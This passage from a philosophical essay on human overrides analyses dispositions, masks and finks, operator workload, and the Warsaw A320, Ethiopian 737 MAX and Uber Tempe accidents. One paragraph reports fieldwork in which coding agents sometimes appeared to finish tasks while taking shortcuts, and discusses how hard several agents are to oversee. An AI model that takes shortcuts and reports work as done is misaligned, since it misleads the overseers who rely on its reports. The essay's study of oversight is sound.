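A specific case is one precise way for the stimulus to occur, such as a fall on Earth from exactly one metre onto a surface of a stated hardness. The packed cup counts as disposed to break when struck because it would break in enough of the possible cases of striking, and it has packing inside in only a minority of them. The account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a plain conditional cannot do because it is either true or false. Jaster's account of abilities has a similar structure, since it requires a large enough proportion of successes.

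Manley and Wasserman let the context determine what proportion is suitable, and it need not be high. In one of their examples, Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening, although he would do so on only about a third of evenings. Vetter objects that they don't say what the proportion must be suitable for. She estimates that a typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in fewer than 1% of all the situations it could be in, because in most of them it would be safely in a cupboard. If the suitable proportion can be almost anything, we learn little from the account until somebody specifies the proportion.

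Vetter also considers a glass with a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. No kind of fall would definitely break it, so on one reading of the account it is not fragile. She solves this by treating each case as a complete course of events, in which the glass either breaks or doesn't, and asking how many of these courses include a breakage. It is natural to count overrides the same way, by asking how many attempts succeeded, without first requiring that some type of emergency guarantee success.

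The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the further difficulty that the cases may not all count equally. Their weights are supposed to depend on the context and on how close each case is to what actually happens, among other things. There are also infinitely many possible cases, so it is hard even to say what a proportion of them would be. A factory can avoid this second problem by counting a finite set of situations, but it still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

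### Work that gets in the way

Johnston's packing prevents the breakage entirely, but many masks only make it less likely or less severe. A lid on a cup of tea keeps in most of the heat, and a sheet of bubble wrap may save a glass on some falls and not on others. Turyn's account covers these partial cases. In slightly simplified form:

> M masks x's disposition to give response r to stimulus s in circumstances C at time t if and only if (1) if x underwent s in C at t, and M and the property that gives x the disposition both remained until some later time t′, x would give r less than if M were absent; (2) M is present at t; and (3) M plays a causal role in that reduction.

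"Less" can mean in fewer cases or to a smaller degree. Suppose a glass would break in 50% of falls in an ordinary kitchen, but in only 20% of the same falls if it were wrapped in bubble wrap. The wrap masks the glass's fragility even when the glass breaks anyway. If the wrapped glass broke just as often but only chipped where it would have shattered, the wrap would still be a mask. The requirement that the glass keep the relevant property excludes finks.

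Turyn doesn't discuss workload, but the definition fits it well if the stimulus is a situation of need and the response is a successful override. An operator handling several other problems may override less often than she would with only one problem to handle, or she may slow the arm without stopping it. She still knows how to override the arm, and the button still works. If the stimulus were instead her pressing the button, work that kept her from reaching it would not be a mask, because the stimulus would never have occurred.

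Some failures occur without a mask. Turyn cites Choi's example of a tossed coin, which lands on heads half the time without anything interfering with a disposition to land on tails. Choi also describes a footballer, Randy, who drops the ball on his way to the end zone, and Turyn agrees with Choi that Randy's ability to score is simply imperfect. Similarly, a supervisor who occasionally fails on a quiet day has an imperfect ability to intervene. Workload is a mask only if it makes her fail more often than she otherwise would.

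A mask can be present on a quiet day, even though there is no workload. Turyn makes a similar point about a sorcerer who stands ready to send a protective shockwave through a glass if anyone drops it. There is no shockwave before the glass falls, but the sorcerer is already there, and Turyn counts his presence as the mask. In a factory, the counterpart of the sorcerer would be the staffing plan that assigns every alarm from eight machines to one person. The plan is in place even on quiet days, so an inspector can read it without waiting for an emergency.

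Johnston's definition requires a mask to be outside the object that has the disposition, and workload is less clearly outside the operator. The alarms are on the screen, but they take up her own attention. Choi, who rejects intrinsic masks, would presumably say that an operator whose attention is full has temporarily lost an ability. Turyn's definition is neutral on intrinsic masks, though he thinks that some intrinsic states, such as being drunk, can interfere with a person's capacities. Workload still resembles packing in that the operator can override again, without retraining, if someone else takes over the other tasks.

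: if someone else takes over the other tasks, the operator can override again without any retraining.

AI agents make this kind of workload easy to create, because one person can start several of them at once. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where the team gives coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, repeatable research tasks and then examines their outputs, logs and failures. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task when it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Finding this out took close review by an expert, and expert attention is scarce when several agents are running.

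Passi and Singh argue that a pause button doesn't help people who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Groups of agents are harder to oversee because failures also arise between them, as when one agent passes incomplete information to another. More reliable agents don't necessarily solve the problem, since people become complacent when failures are rare.

This evidence makes it plausible that workload masks the ability to override, but it doesn't measure the effect. The laboratory team reviewed runs after they had finished, which is easier than watching several agents live, and such observations cannot establish how many fewer overrides succeed with each additional agent. Turyn's definition suggests an experiment in which equally skilled operators face the same faults, some while supervising one agent and others while supervising five. The difference between their success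 rates would show how strong the mask is.

### A thousand situations

Some invented figures show what a proportion account implies for such an operator. Suppose a supervisor tries to stop her robot, or ought to, in 1,000 situations. Of these, 990 are routine, such as a maintenance check or the end of a shift, and she succeeds in 98% of them. Intervention is needed in the other 10, and she succeeds in 20% of those.

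She can expect 970.2 successes in the routine situations and 2 in the situations of need, or 97.2% of the 1,000 situations. If a suitable proportion is 95%, she has the ability to stop the robot, although she fails in eight emergencies out of ten.

Her performance in emergencies hardly affects her overall rate, which would be 97.0% if she failed in all ten and 98.0% if she succeeded in all ten. Slightly better routine performance could hide this one-point difference between a useless emergency stop and a perfect one.

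The obvious remedy is to count each situation of need as much as *w* routine situations. Her weighted success rate is then (970.2 + 2*w*) / (990 + 10*w*).

| Weight of each situation of need | Weighted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 90.8% |
| 99 | 59.0% |
| 1,000 | 27.0% |

With a requirement of 95%, she passes at a weight of three and fails at a weight of four. At a weight of 99, the ten emergencies together count as much as all the routine situations. As the weight increases further, the rate approaches 20%, which is the rate for the emergencies alone.

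Her 20% success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether workload is to blame. If a second person took over her other tasks and her success rate in the same emergencies rose to 90%, workload would have been masking an ability she already had, and the employer should change the staffing. If the rate stayed at 20%, she would be more like Kittle's nervous driver in a blizzard, who was never able to drive in such conditions, and she would need training or a different control.

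Closeness to what actually happens is a poor guide for setting the weights, because routine situations are common and would count for most. Letting the context of the conversation set them isn't much better. A manufacturer promising a buyer that operators can stop the robot may be thinking of the 97.2%, while a worker who hears the same promise is thinking of the day the arm swings towards him.

Vetter asks "suitable for what?", and here the proportion has to be suitable for deciding whether people may work beside the robot. A failed routine stop might delay production by a few minutes, while someone might lose a hand if an emergency stop failed. If the failures were weighted by their harm, the routine situations would barely matter. It would be simpler to make the situation of need the stimulus and report the 20% separately. Somebody would still have to decide what rate is acceptable, and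 the people who stand near the arm have a strong claim to take part, since they would suffer the injuries.

A separate figure for emergencies is imprecise because emergencies are rare. If the 20% came from two successes in ten emergencies, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 56%. The routine figure would be far more precise, which might tempt an assessor to rely on it even though it doesn't measure success in emergencies.

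The count also depends on what the factory records. If the supervisor had been too busy to press the button in six of the eight failed emergencies, and the console logged only presses, those six failures would be missing from the record. Her overall rate would rise to 97.8%, and her rate in situations of need would appear to be two out of four.

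## Two aircraft whose controls failed under the conditions that called for them

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw. For several seconds after its right wheels touched down, its pilots could not deploy two of the devices that slow an airliner. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. Its pilots had stopped the software that was pushing the nose down, but they could not reverse its effect. Both aircraft's flight recorders survived, so we can follow each crew's attempt to intervene almost second by second and see why it failed. The investigators did not use the terms "fink" or "mask", and applying them to these findings is an interpretation.

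### Warsaw: a landing on one leg

An airliner has three main ways of slowing down after it lands. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise and destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' airflow forwards. The wheels also have brakes. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the Airbus A320 deployed them only when its sensors indicated that it was on the ground. The official Polish investigation, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the conditions:

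- The ground spoilers extended only if each of the two main landing gears bore at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were under that load. Wheel speed made no difference to them.

A cold front was crossing the airport as the flight approached. The crew heard three warnings of windshear, an abrupt change in the wind, and added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower reported a moderate wind from the front right, but the wind was swinging round behind the aircraft. At touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

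The investigators reconstructed the rest from the flight data recorder:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Distance along the runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear touches down | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 15:33:51 | Nose gear touches down | 1,028 m | 164 knots |
| 15:33:52 | Crew sets reverser levers to full | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear registers contact | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
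| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully up | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 15:34:02 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
| 15:34:19 | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

Three seconds later the aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. Of the 70 people aboard, the captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

The left gear took so long to register because the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight at that speed, and the bank put the rest on the right leg. The jolt of the right wheels touching down misled the pilots into thinking both sides were down. They tried the wheel brakes, which did nothing, and the pilot flying asked his colleague to help. The crew had no control that would have made the other devices work sooner. The Main Commission found that in an emergency the crew was "unable to override the lock-out".

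The report puts the delay at about nine seconds, the interval between the two main gears touching down. That figure is right for the spoilers if the crew had armed them before landing. It is slightly misleading for the reversers, because the crew did not set the levers to full until about four seconds after the first contact. The lockout therefore blocked the pilots' command for about five seconds, during which the aircraft travelled about 410 metres.

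The report is less clear about the wheel brakes. In its description of the aircraft, they depend on wheel speed and not on the shock absorbers, but in its analysis, all three systems became available only when the left gear registered the landing. The brakes began to work about four seconds after that.

Between the left gear's contact and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed at an average of about 1.9 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation, if it had begun to slow at that rate when the crew set the levers, it would still have run off the end, but at about 50 knots instead of 72, with less than half the energy. If it had begun when the right wheels touched, it would have stopped about 40 metres before the end. The calculation overstates the benefit of earlier braking, because brakes do little on a wheel that bears hardly any weight. Still, it suggests that the lockout made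 the accident worse, and that without it the aircraft might have stopped just short of the end.

The Main Commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause, and said the aircraft's design had affected their actions. The pilots could have noticed the tailwind on their own displays. They could also have abandoned the landing and climbed away, which the Commission judged to be justified and still feasible. But this alternative to braking was useful only if they knew that the brakes would not work in time.

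### A control that works on every day but one

The reversers were already unavailable when the crew reached for the levers, and would have been unavailable even if nobody had touched them. Since pulling the levers did not disable the reversers, this is not a classic fink. It could be called a mask, because the machinery was sound and was only prevented from moving, but that label does not explain why the control failed on that landing and not on another. The packing in Johnston's cup is there whether or not anyone knocks the cup, whereas this obstacle arose with the emergency.

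Some of what went wrong at Warsaw increased the need for braking, some delayed the braking systems, and some did both. The tailwind raised the aircraft's speed over the ground, which made hard braking necessary, but it did not add lift. The bank kept weight off the left leg, which delayed the spoilers and reversers but did not otherwise lengthen the stop. The extra airspeed gave the aircraft more energy to lose and also kept the wings lifting, so the shock absorbers stayed extended. The water on the runway probably had both effects too, because it reduced the tyres' grip and would have slowed the wheel spin-up on which the brakes depended.

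The weather and the manner of landing therefore created the need for the control and also made it unavailable. Lewis's precursor, an earlier event that causes both the blow and the loss of fragility, has the same structure. An investigator at Warsaw could not set this common cause aside, as Lewis could when he treated it as a distraction in a theory of dispositions.

Suppose, as a purer case, that a single condition both makes a control necessary and disables it. On a day without the condition, nobody needs the control, but it would work if someone tried it, because the closest situation in which someone tries it also lacks the condition. The statement "it would work if tried now" is therefore true on every such day and false whenever someone needs the control.

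A good overall record would not reveal this problem, just as the supervisor's routine successes hid her failures in emergencies, and a mechanic would find no fault. The aircraft at Warsaw had made 6,721 flights, and the investigators found it serviceable.

The A320's logic was not as bad as this. The control failed in one type of emergency but would have worked in others. For example, a firm, level landing on an icy runway would also have called for full reverse thrust, but the control would have worked because both shock absorbers would have compressed at once. An assessor would need to know how common each type of emergency is.

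A control that fails whenever someone tries to use it is much easier to detect than one that the emergency disables, even though an operator in trouble would experience both as a control that does nothing. The packing robot's relay trips at every press of the stop button, so anyone who presses the button on a quiet day and watches the arm will discover the problem. A control that the emergency disables will pass that test every time. To find the fault, a tester has to reproduce the conditions of the emergency, or read the logic and work out when those conditions are likely to occur together.

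### Flight 302: stopping the fault and keeping its effects

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a movable surface at the tail, the horizontal stabiliser, sets the aircraft's trim. When the aircraft is in trim, it holds its attitude without the pilot pushing or pulling on the control column. If the stabiliser is far from the right setting, a condition called mistrim, the pilot has to push or pull to compensate. The setting runs from 0 to 17 units, and lower settings push the nose down.

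Pilots can press thumb switches on the control wheel to move the stabiliser with an electric motor, or turn a large wheel beside the seat to move it by hand. Software can also run the motor. On the MAX, one such program was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be approaching a stall. MCAS acted only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and it relied on one sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air.

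Shortly after take-off that sensor failed. According to the Ethiopian accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022), the left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one never exceeded 15.3. The captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and his display showed too low an airspeed. When the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, moving the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. By the end the captain was pulling on the column with about 90 pounds (40 kilograms) of force.

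He pressed the thumb switches for two seconds, which brought the stabiliser setting up to 2.3 units. The switches overrode MCAS whenever a pilot used them, but MCAS acted again if the sensor still indicated a high angle five seconds after he let go. MCAS then activated a second time, and the captain held the switches for nine seconds, which cut the activation short and brought the stabiliser back to 2.3 units.

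The first officer then suggested using the stabiliser cutout switches, which disconnect power to the trim motor, and the captain agreed. A few seconds later MCAS gave a third command, but with the power cut, the stabiliser did not move. The thumb switches use the same motor, so they no longer worked either. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the pilots could now correct it only with the hand wheel.

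Both men pulled to keep the nose up. EAIB found that it rose when they pulled together and fell when only one did. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the speed passed the aircraft's 340-knot limit. After about a minute the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it by hand. The voice recorder picked up a click like the sound of the wheel's handle folding out. About five seconds later the first officer said that trimming by hand was not working either.

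Returning the stabiliser to 4.6 units, its setting before MCAS first acted, would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel at 15 turns a unit, and the first officer may not have managed even one. When pilots hold the nose up against a mistrimmed stabiliser, air loads on the tail resist the wheel. These loads grow roughly with the square of the airspeed. The speed had been 267 knots when MCAS first acted, and the increase since then had raised the loads by at least 60%. *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations*, from the aviation news site The Air Current, describes this lock-up of the wheel but calls its contribution to the crash unclear. The recording is consistent with a wheel too stiff to turn, but it cannot show how hard the first officer tried.

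More than two minutes after the cutout, the captain said that pulling was not enough. The crew put the switches back, which restored the electric trim and MCAS together. They made two brief inputs with the thumb switches. Five seconds after the second, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The nose dropped, and the crew could not raise it again even with up to 180 pounds of force. The recording ended 23 seconds after that last activation began.

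### Sorting the attempts

The crew of flight 302 tried several controls, and they failed in different ways.

| Attempt | What happened | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the column back | Automatic trim continued | Removed by what created the need |
| Press the thumb switches | Trim reversed, then MCAS acted again | Successful but temporary |
| Use the cutout switches | MCAS stopped, electric trim lost | Resembles a fink |
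| Turn the wheel by hand | No useful movement | Mask |
| Engage the autopilot | Disconnect warning | Removed by what created the need |

The cutout is the closest case to Martin's wire. The crew needed to stop the automatic trim and then correct its effects, but the switches the aircraft provided for this also cut power to the motor that the correction required. Once the crew used them, the captain could no longer retrim electrically, because part of the causal basis of that ability, a powered circuit, was gone.

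The cutout switches only partly resemble Martin's wire. Touching the wire removes the disposition that the touch would otherwise reveal. The switches did what they were for, but using them removed a different capacity, the power to retrim. They count as a fink only if we treat the whole rescue as the attempt and a return to level flight as the response. That seems a reasonable way to describe an override, which can mean correcting a system as well as stopping it. An assessor who asked only whether the crew could stop MCAS would correctly conclude that they could, but would miss that stopping it this way also removed the power to retrim.

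Nobody had hidden the loss of electric trim. A pilot on the ground could discover it in a few seconds by moving the switches and then pressing the thumb control. But the pilot could still turn the wheel there, and would have no reason to think that this alternative might fail.

The stiff wheel fits the idea of a mask better. The handle, cables and tail mechanism were all still there, and the wheel kept its disposition to move the stabiliser, but air pressure, which was external to the wheel, stopped that disposition from showing. On Turyn's definition a mask can be partial, which suits this case because the wheel would have become easier to turn as the aircraft slowed. There was also a second mask, because turning the wheel and holding the nose up interfered with each other. If the first officer used both hands on the wheel, the captain had to hold the nose up alone, and the nose fell.

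But the emergency that created the need for the wheel also produced the mask. At low speed and close to the right setting, the wheel turns freely, and a pilot has little reason to use it. The further the stabiliser is from that setting, the more the pilot needs the wheel and the harder it is to turn. The failure was still a mask, because the wheel kept its causal basis and the emergency blocked its effect. Whether a failure is a fink or a mask therefore doesn't depend on whether the attempt or the emergency triggers it.

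The column and the autopilot are closer to the Warsaw case. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted any trim that was pushing the nose down. According to EAIB, Boeing changed this for the MAX so that pulling back did not interrupt the trim while MCAS was active. A pilot could therefore rely on the old response except when MCAS was trimming against him.

The autopilot might have helped, because MCAS does not operate while the autopilot is on. But the autopilot engages only if the force on the column is below 5 pounds, and the crew had been pulling with an average of 94 pounds. They tried to engage it just after restoring the switches and got a warning. The mistrim gave them a reason to want the autopilot, but it was enough by itself to keep the autopilot from engaging. Even if the autopilot had engaged, it would still have been using the faulty sensor, which had already led it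 to put the nose down earlier in the flight.

### Whether the crew could have recovered

The Ethiopian investigators thought that the crew had lost any chance of recovery. Their statement of probable cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributes the accident to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS following a faulty sensor input, and describes the system's activation as "unrecoverable". The French and American investigators were not satisfied with the treatment of the pilots' part in the accident.

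France's investigation bureau, the BEA, considered the crew's performance "insufficiently addressed", particularly before MCAS first acted. It wanted a fuller explanation in terms of the pilots' training and experience and the airline's organisation. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, the bureau said the crew had not applied the checklists or reduced thrust, had used the autopilot contrary to procedure, and had made too little use of the electric trim. FlightGlobal adds that the US National Transportation Safety Board had made similar comments. The board published its comments itself, which NTSB (2022) calls an "unusual step", because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of its final report.

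The flight data partly support the point about electric trim. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 units a second, so its second activation, which lasted about seven seconds, must have taken the setting from 2.3 to about 0.4. The captain then brought it back to 2.3 in nine seconds, or roughly 0.2 units a second. At that rate, another 11 or 12 seconds on the thumb switches would have returned it to 4.6. MCAS could not have interfered, because it acted only after he released the switches. If he had then used the cutout switches, the aircraft would have been nearly trimmed and he would no longer have needed the motor.

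The aircraft was probably recoverable at 05:40:37, when he released the switches. A minute later, with the motor disconnected and the wheel hard to move, it may not have been. After he restored the switches, he had another ten seconds in which holding the thumb control might have helped, if the motor could still move the stabiliser against the load. Whether the crew could have recovered therefore depends on the point in the flight, and "unrecoverable" describes the last minutes more accurately than the first.

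Pilots can have a control that would work and still not know how to use it. An emergency directive had already warned that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim, and according to its records, the airline revised the flight manual in response. Boeing had also designed the aircraft assuming that pilots would use the thumb switches to return it completely to trim. But the captain was 29 and had flown the MAX for 103 hours, his first officer had 361 hours in total, and they were dealing with a shaking column, a ground-proximity warning and false readings. The captain stopped trimming when the ground-proximity warning stopped, and he could understandably have concluded then that the problem was under control.

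The same goes for thrust. Slowing down would have made the wheel easier to turn, so the crew had some control over how strong the mask was. But the captain's display put his airspeed within a red and black band that can mean either dangerously slow or dangerously fast, and the shaking column indicated a stall. A pilot who fears a stall has a strong reason to keep the power on. The faulty sensor had therefore both set off MCAS and made slowing down look like a mistake.

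The French criticism and the Ethiopian emphasis on MCAS are compatible, because a crew can have the means to intervene in circumstances where few people would use them well. The difference between the two accounts may matter a great deal for assigning responsibility, but someone deciding whether passengers may rely on such an override should want to know how many ordinary crews would have held the switch for 20 seconds.

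### Why designers install lockouts

Even after Warsaw, designers have good reason not to give pilots the final say over ground spoilers and thrust reversers, because either can destroy an aircraft if it deploys in flight. In 1970 the first officer of an Air Canada DC-8 deployed the ground spoilers by mistake about 60 feet above the runway at Toronto. The aircraft hit the ground, climbed away and broke up, killing all 109 people aboard. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed out of Bangkok, killing all 223 people aboard.

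A lockout like the A320's prevents spoilers and reversers from deploying in the air, but it sometimes delays them on the ground. Suppose that deployment in flight would kill all 70 people aboard an aircraft, and that a delay on the ground would kill two, as at Warsaw. The lockout would then save lives overall as long as fatal delays were less than 35 times as common as the in-flight deployments it prevented. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an engineer might defend the lockout even after reading the accident report.

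The pilots' mistake at Warsaw strengthens the case for the lockout. They thought both main gears were on the ground when one was not. If they could have forced the spoilers up, they would have been acting on a false belief. That would have helped at Warsaw, because the aircraft needed to lose lift, but acting on the same belief at 30 feet might have killed everyone. A lockout exists partly because people misjudge whether they have landed, and an emergency override would rely on that same judgement.

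The lockout could be redesigned rather than removed. The aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read zero when the right wheels touched. A rule that combined a low height with weight on one leg might have allowed the spoilers to deploy several seconds earlier while still preventing deployment high above the runway. Such a rule would need testing because it would introduce errors of its own. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus analyse whether crews could use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the logic, but it left the details open.

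The design of the 737 MAX can also be defended in part. MCAS was meant to act near a stall, and a pilot approaches a stall by pulling the column back. If pulling had interrupted MCAS, it would have switched off just when it was meant to act. A cutout that disconnects the whole motor is useful when a crew doesn't know the cause of a fault, because it stops the motor whether the problem is in the software, the wiring or a jammed thumb switch. But it also removes the working control along with the faulty one.

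Separate switches for the automatic commands and the thumb control would have let this crew stop MCAS and keep trimming electrically. They would also have given a crew with a different fault one more decision to make quickly, and perhaps wrongly. That drawback seems small compared with a procedure that can leave two pilots with a stiff trim wheel, no electric trim, and an aircraft that neither can hold level alone.

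## The coma patient, the phobic and the safety driver in Tempe: people who cannot try

Both aircrews knew something was wrong and tried to fix it. An override can also fail because nobody attempts it, even though the control works and there is time to use it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator sat behind the wheel, and the car would have slowed if she had braked. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

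In what philosophers call an "averted attempt", a person would succeed if she tried, but something prevents her from trying. The best-known example is a coma patient, described by Peter van Inwagen in 1983. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster 2017) calls her Betty. Betty cannot raise her arm. But she would try to raise it only if she were awake, and then it would go up. So she would raise her arm if she tried, and the simple conditional analysis wrongly implies that she has the ability. Keith Lehrer made the same point with a man so afraid of spiders that he cannot bring himself to try to touch one.

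We made the conditional true in these examples by imagining the coma or the phobia away, which might look like a trick, because Lewis would have us add only the attempt. An earlier example of Lehrer's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids this difficulty. Someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. His arm and hand are sound, so if we keep the aversion and add only the choice to take a red one, he takes it. But as things are, he is "utterly unable to touch one".

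The simple analysis also denies abilities that people have. In a 1956 lecture, J. L. Austin described a good golfer who misses an easy putt. The golfer tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed the putt if he had tried, and the analysis implies that he was unable to. A defender can reply that he kept his general ability to sink such putts and lacked only the specific ability on that occasion. Vetter and Jaster show that the defender must then say the same about every failed attempt. If you try to pick up a coin and it slips, the defender has to say that you were unable to pick it up just then.

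An accident investigator who relied on the simple analysis could make both mistakes. She could conclude that an operator who fumbled one attempt had been unable to stop the machine, and that an unconscious operator had been able to stop it because the pedal worked.

### Abilities as dispositions to succeed

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have tried to rescue the idea behind the analysis. Finks and masks had already refuted the simple analysis of dispositions, but nobody concluded that glasses are not fragile. Perhaps the simple analysis of abilities fails for the same reason, and abilities are themselves a kind of disposition. In outline, their view is:

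> An agent has the ability to do A if and only if she has the disposition to do A when she tries to do A.

They wanted to show that free will is compatible with determinism. A lump of sugar is soluble even if the laws of nature guarantee that it will never get wet, and on their view a person can have an unused ability in the same way.

The view deals well with masks. Someone who can do a handstand does not lose that ability by stepping onto a rocking boat, even though she would fall over if she tried one there. Averted attempts are harder for it, because Betty seems to have the disposition for the same reason the conditional was true of her. The part of her that turns an attempt into a raised arm may work perfectly.

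Fara answers that nothing has a disposition to respond to a stimulus it cannot undergo. Nobody can drop a rubber ball that is nailed to a wall, so Fara says it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Likewise, Betty cannot try to raise her arm, so she has no disposition to raise it when she tries. Clarke objected in 2009 that salt would then stop being soluble once sealed in an unbreakable container. Vetter and Jaster accept that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings, but they think Fara's principle would make nearly all dispositions depend on them.

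If a stop button is under a cover that nobody can open, Fara's principle correctly implies that the supervisor cannot use the button to stop the robot. But it also implies that the button has lost its disposition to halt the robot, which seems wrong because the button would still work if a technician removed the cover.

Vihvelin's answer depends on how the coma works. If it has disabled the mechanism that turns attempts into movements, Betty has no disposition to raise her arm and is unable to. If the mechanism is intact and the coma only keeps her from trying, Vihvelin's view allows two answers. In some conversations we may say that Betty can raise her arm but cannot try to. In others we use "ability" to mean a bundle of dispositions, including those involved in forming intentions and choosing for reasons, and Betty lacks some of these. Vihvelin treats Lehrer's sweets similarly. According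 to Clarke, she holds that the man is able to take a red one and lacks only the ability to choose to.

Vetter and Jaster think this only moves the problem. Suppose Betty's coma prevents her from having any mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that would take her from one to the next. If she had the thought "279 plus 315", she would go on to think "594". All the dispositions in Vihvelin's bundle are present, but Betty cannot do the sum because she cannot have the first thought. A disposition can survive even if its stimulus never comes, but Vetter and Jaster argue that an ability, in at least one important sense, requires that the agent be able to initiate the action.

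Clarke reaches a similar conclusion using an example of someone who is conscious. A clever and healthy medieval knight cannot look around for an iPhone, because he has no idea what one is and so cannot form the intention to look for it. The lack of iPhones in his castle is not what prevents him, since people often look for things that are not there. Clarke adds that even if we insist on crediting such people with some kind of ability, it is hardly up to them whether they act.

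In Clarke's other example, a nerve bundle between Sam's brain and his right shoulder is loose and would disconnect if he tried to raise his arm. On Vihvelin's account, which builds on Lewis's, whether Sam is able to raise it depends on what would happen if he tried and the nerves stayed connected. The account therefore seems to imply that he is able to, which Clarke finds unwelcome. The packing robot's relay raised the same problem for Lewis's account.

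*Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle, 2010) bases the objection on responsibility. Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair and watches a child drown in a lake. He still has the general ability to swim, which Whittle calls a global ability, but it is irrelevant to whether we should blame him, because what matters is what he could do while tied to the chair. For the same reason, she says, we do not hold a man in a coma responsible for staying in bed, even if he would get up if he decided to.

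These critics show that an override requires more than a disposition to succeed when trying, because the operator must also be in a position to try. For reliability, though, a disposition is a better standard than an ability. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. They count this against the dispositional theory, since a disposition has to show itself fairly regularly. An override needs that regularity, because nobody could safely work beside a machine if its operator almost always failed when trying to stop it.

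### The last six seconds

The Tempe car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system drove the car on a fixed loop through the city. The operator's job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. Touching the brake would have returned control to her immediately, so the system did not lock her out.

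The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never identified her as one. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classed her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the class changed it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

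If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system suppressed its own braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If the system still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, without braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact.

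This table combines the NTSB's timeline with a rough calculation of what braking could still have achieved. The last column assumes immediate full braking at the rate police thought possible on that road.

| Seconds before impact | Car and pedestrian | Operator | Effect of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead | Looking down | Car stops in time |
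| 3.9 | Car leaves a curve, 243 feet away; pedestrian has just entered the next lane | Looking down | Car stops in time |
| 2.5 | System predicts a bicycle travelling along the next lane | Looking down | Car stops in time |
| 1.2 | System recognises the emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down | Car just stops in time |
| 1.0 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up | Impact at about 13 mph |
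| 0.2 | Alert sounds | Looking at the road | Impact at about 36 mph |
| 0.02 | Car travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left | No useful effect |

The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped short of the pedestrian if the operator had braked fully by about two seconds before the impact. That figure is cautious, since by the same rough calculation the car would have stopped with about 50 feet to spare. She could have waited until about 1.1 seconds before the impact if she had then pressed the brake immediately.

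That night, the safety driver started steering about a second after she looked up and braked about 1.7 seconds after. With the same reaction times, she would have had to look up about 2.8 seconds before the impact to stop the car. Her last glance down lasted about five seconds, so a glance of about three seconds might have been short enough. This assumes that she would have noticed the pedestrian immediately. The dashboard video shows the pedestrian only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the video suggests, and that nothing had blocked the driver's view.

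An attentive driver might have missed the pedestrian at first, because drivers on a curve do not usually look outside their lane. The NTSB would have expected an attentive driver to see her once the road straightened. It concluded that the driver would then have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

### What the operator was able to do

While the operator was looking down at the console, she could have braked on a whim, and the car would have stopped. But she could not have braked in response to the woman crossing the road, because she did not know anyone was there. The ability to respond to a hazard is what matters for an override, since an operator who brakes at random may occasionally save someone by luck but is not supervising the car.

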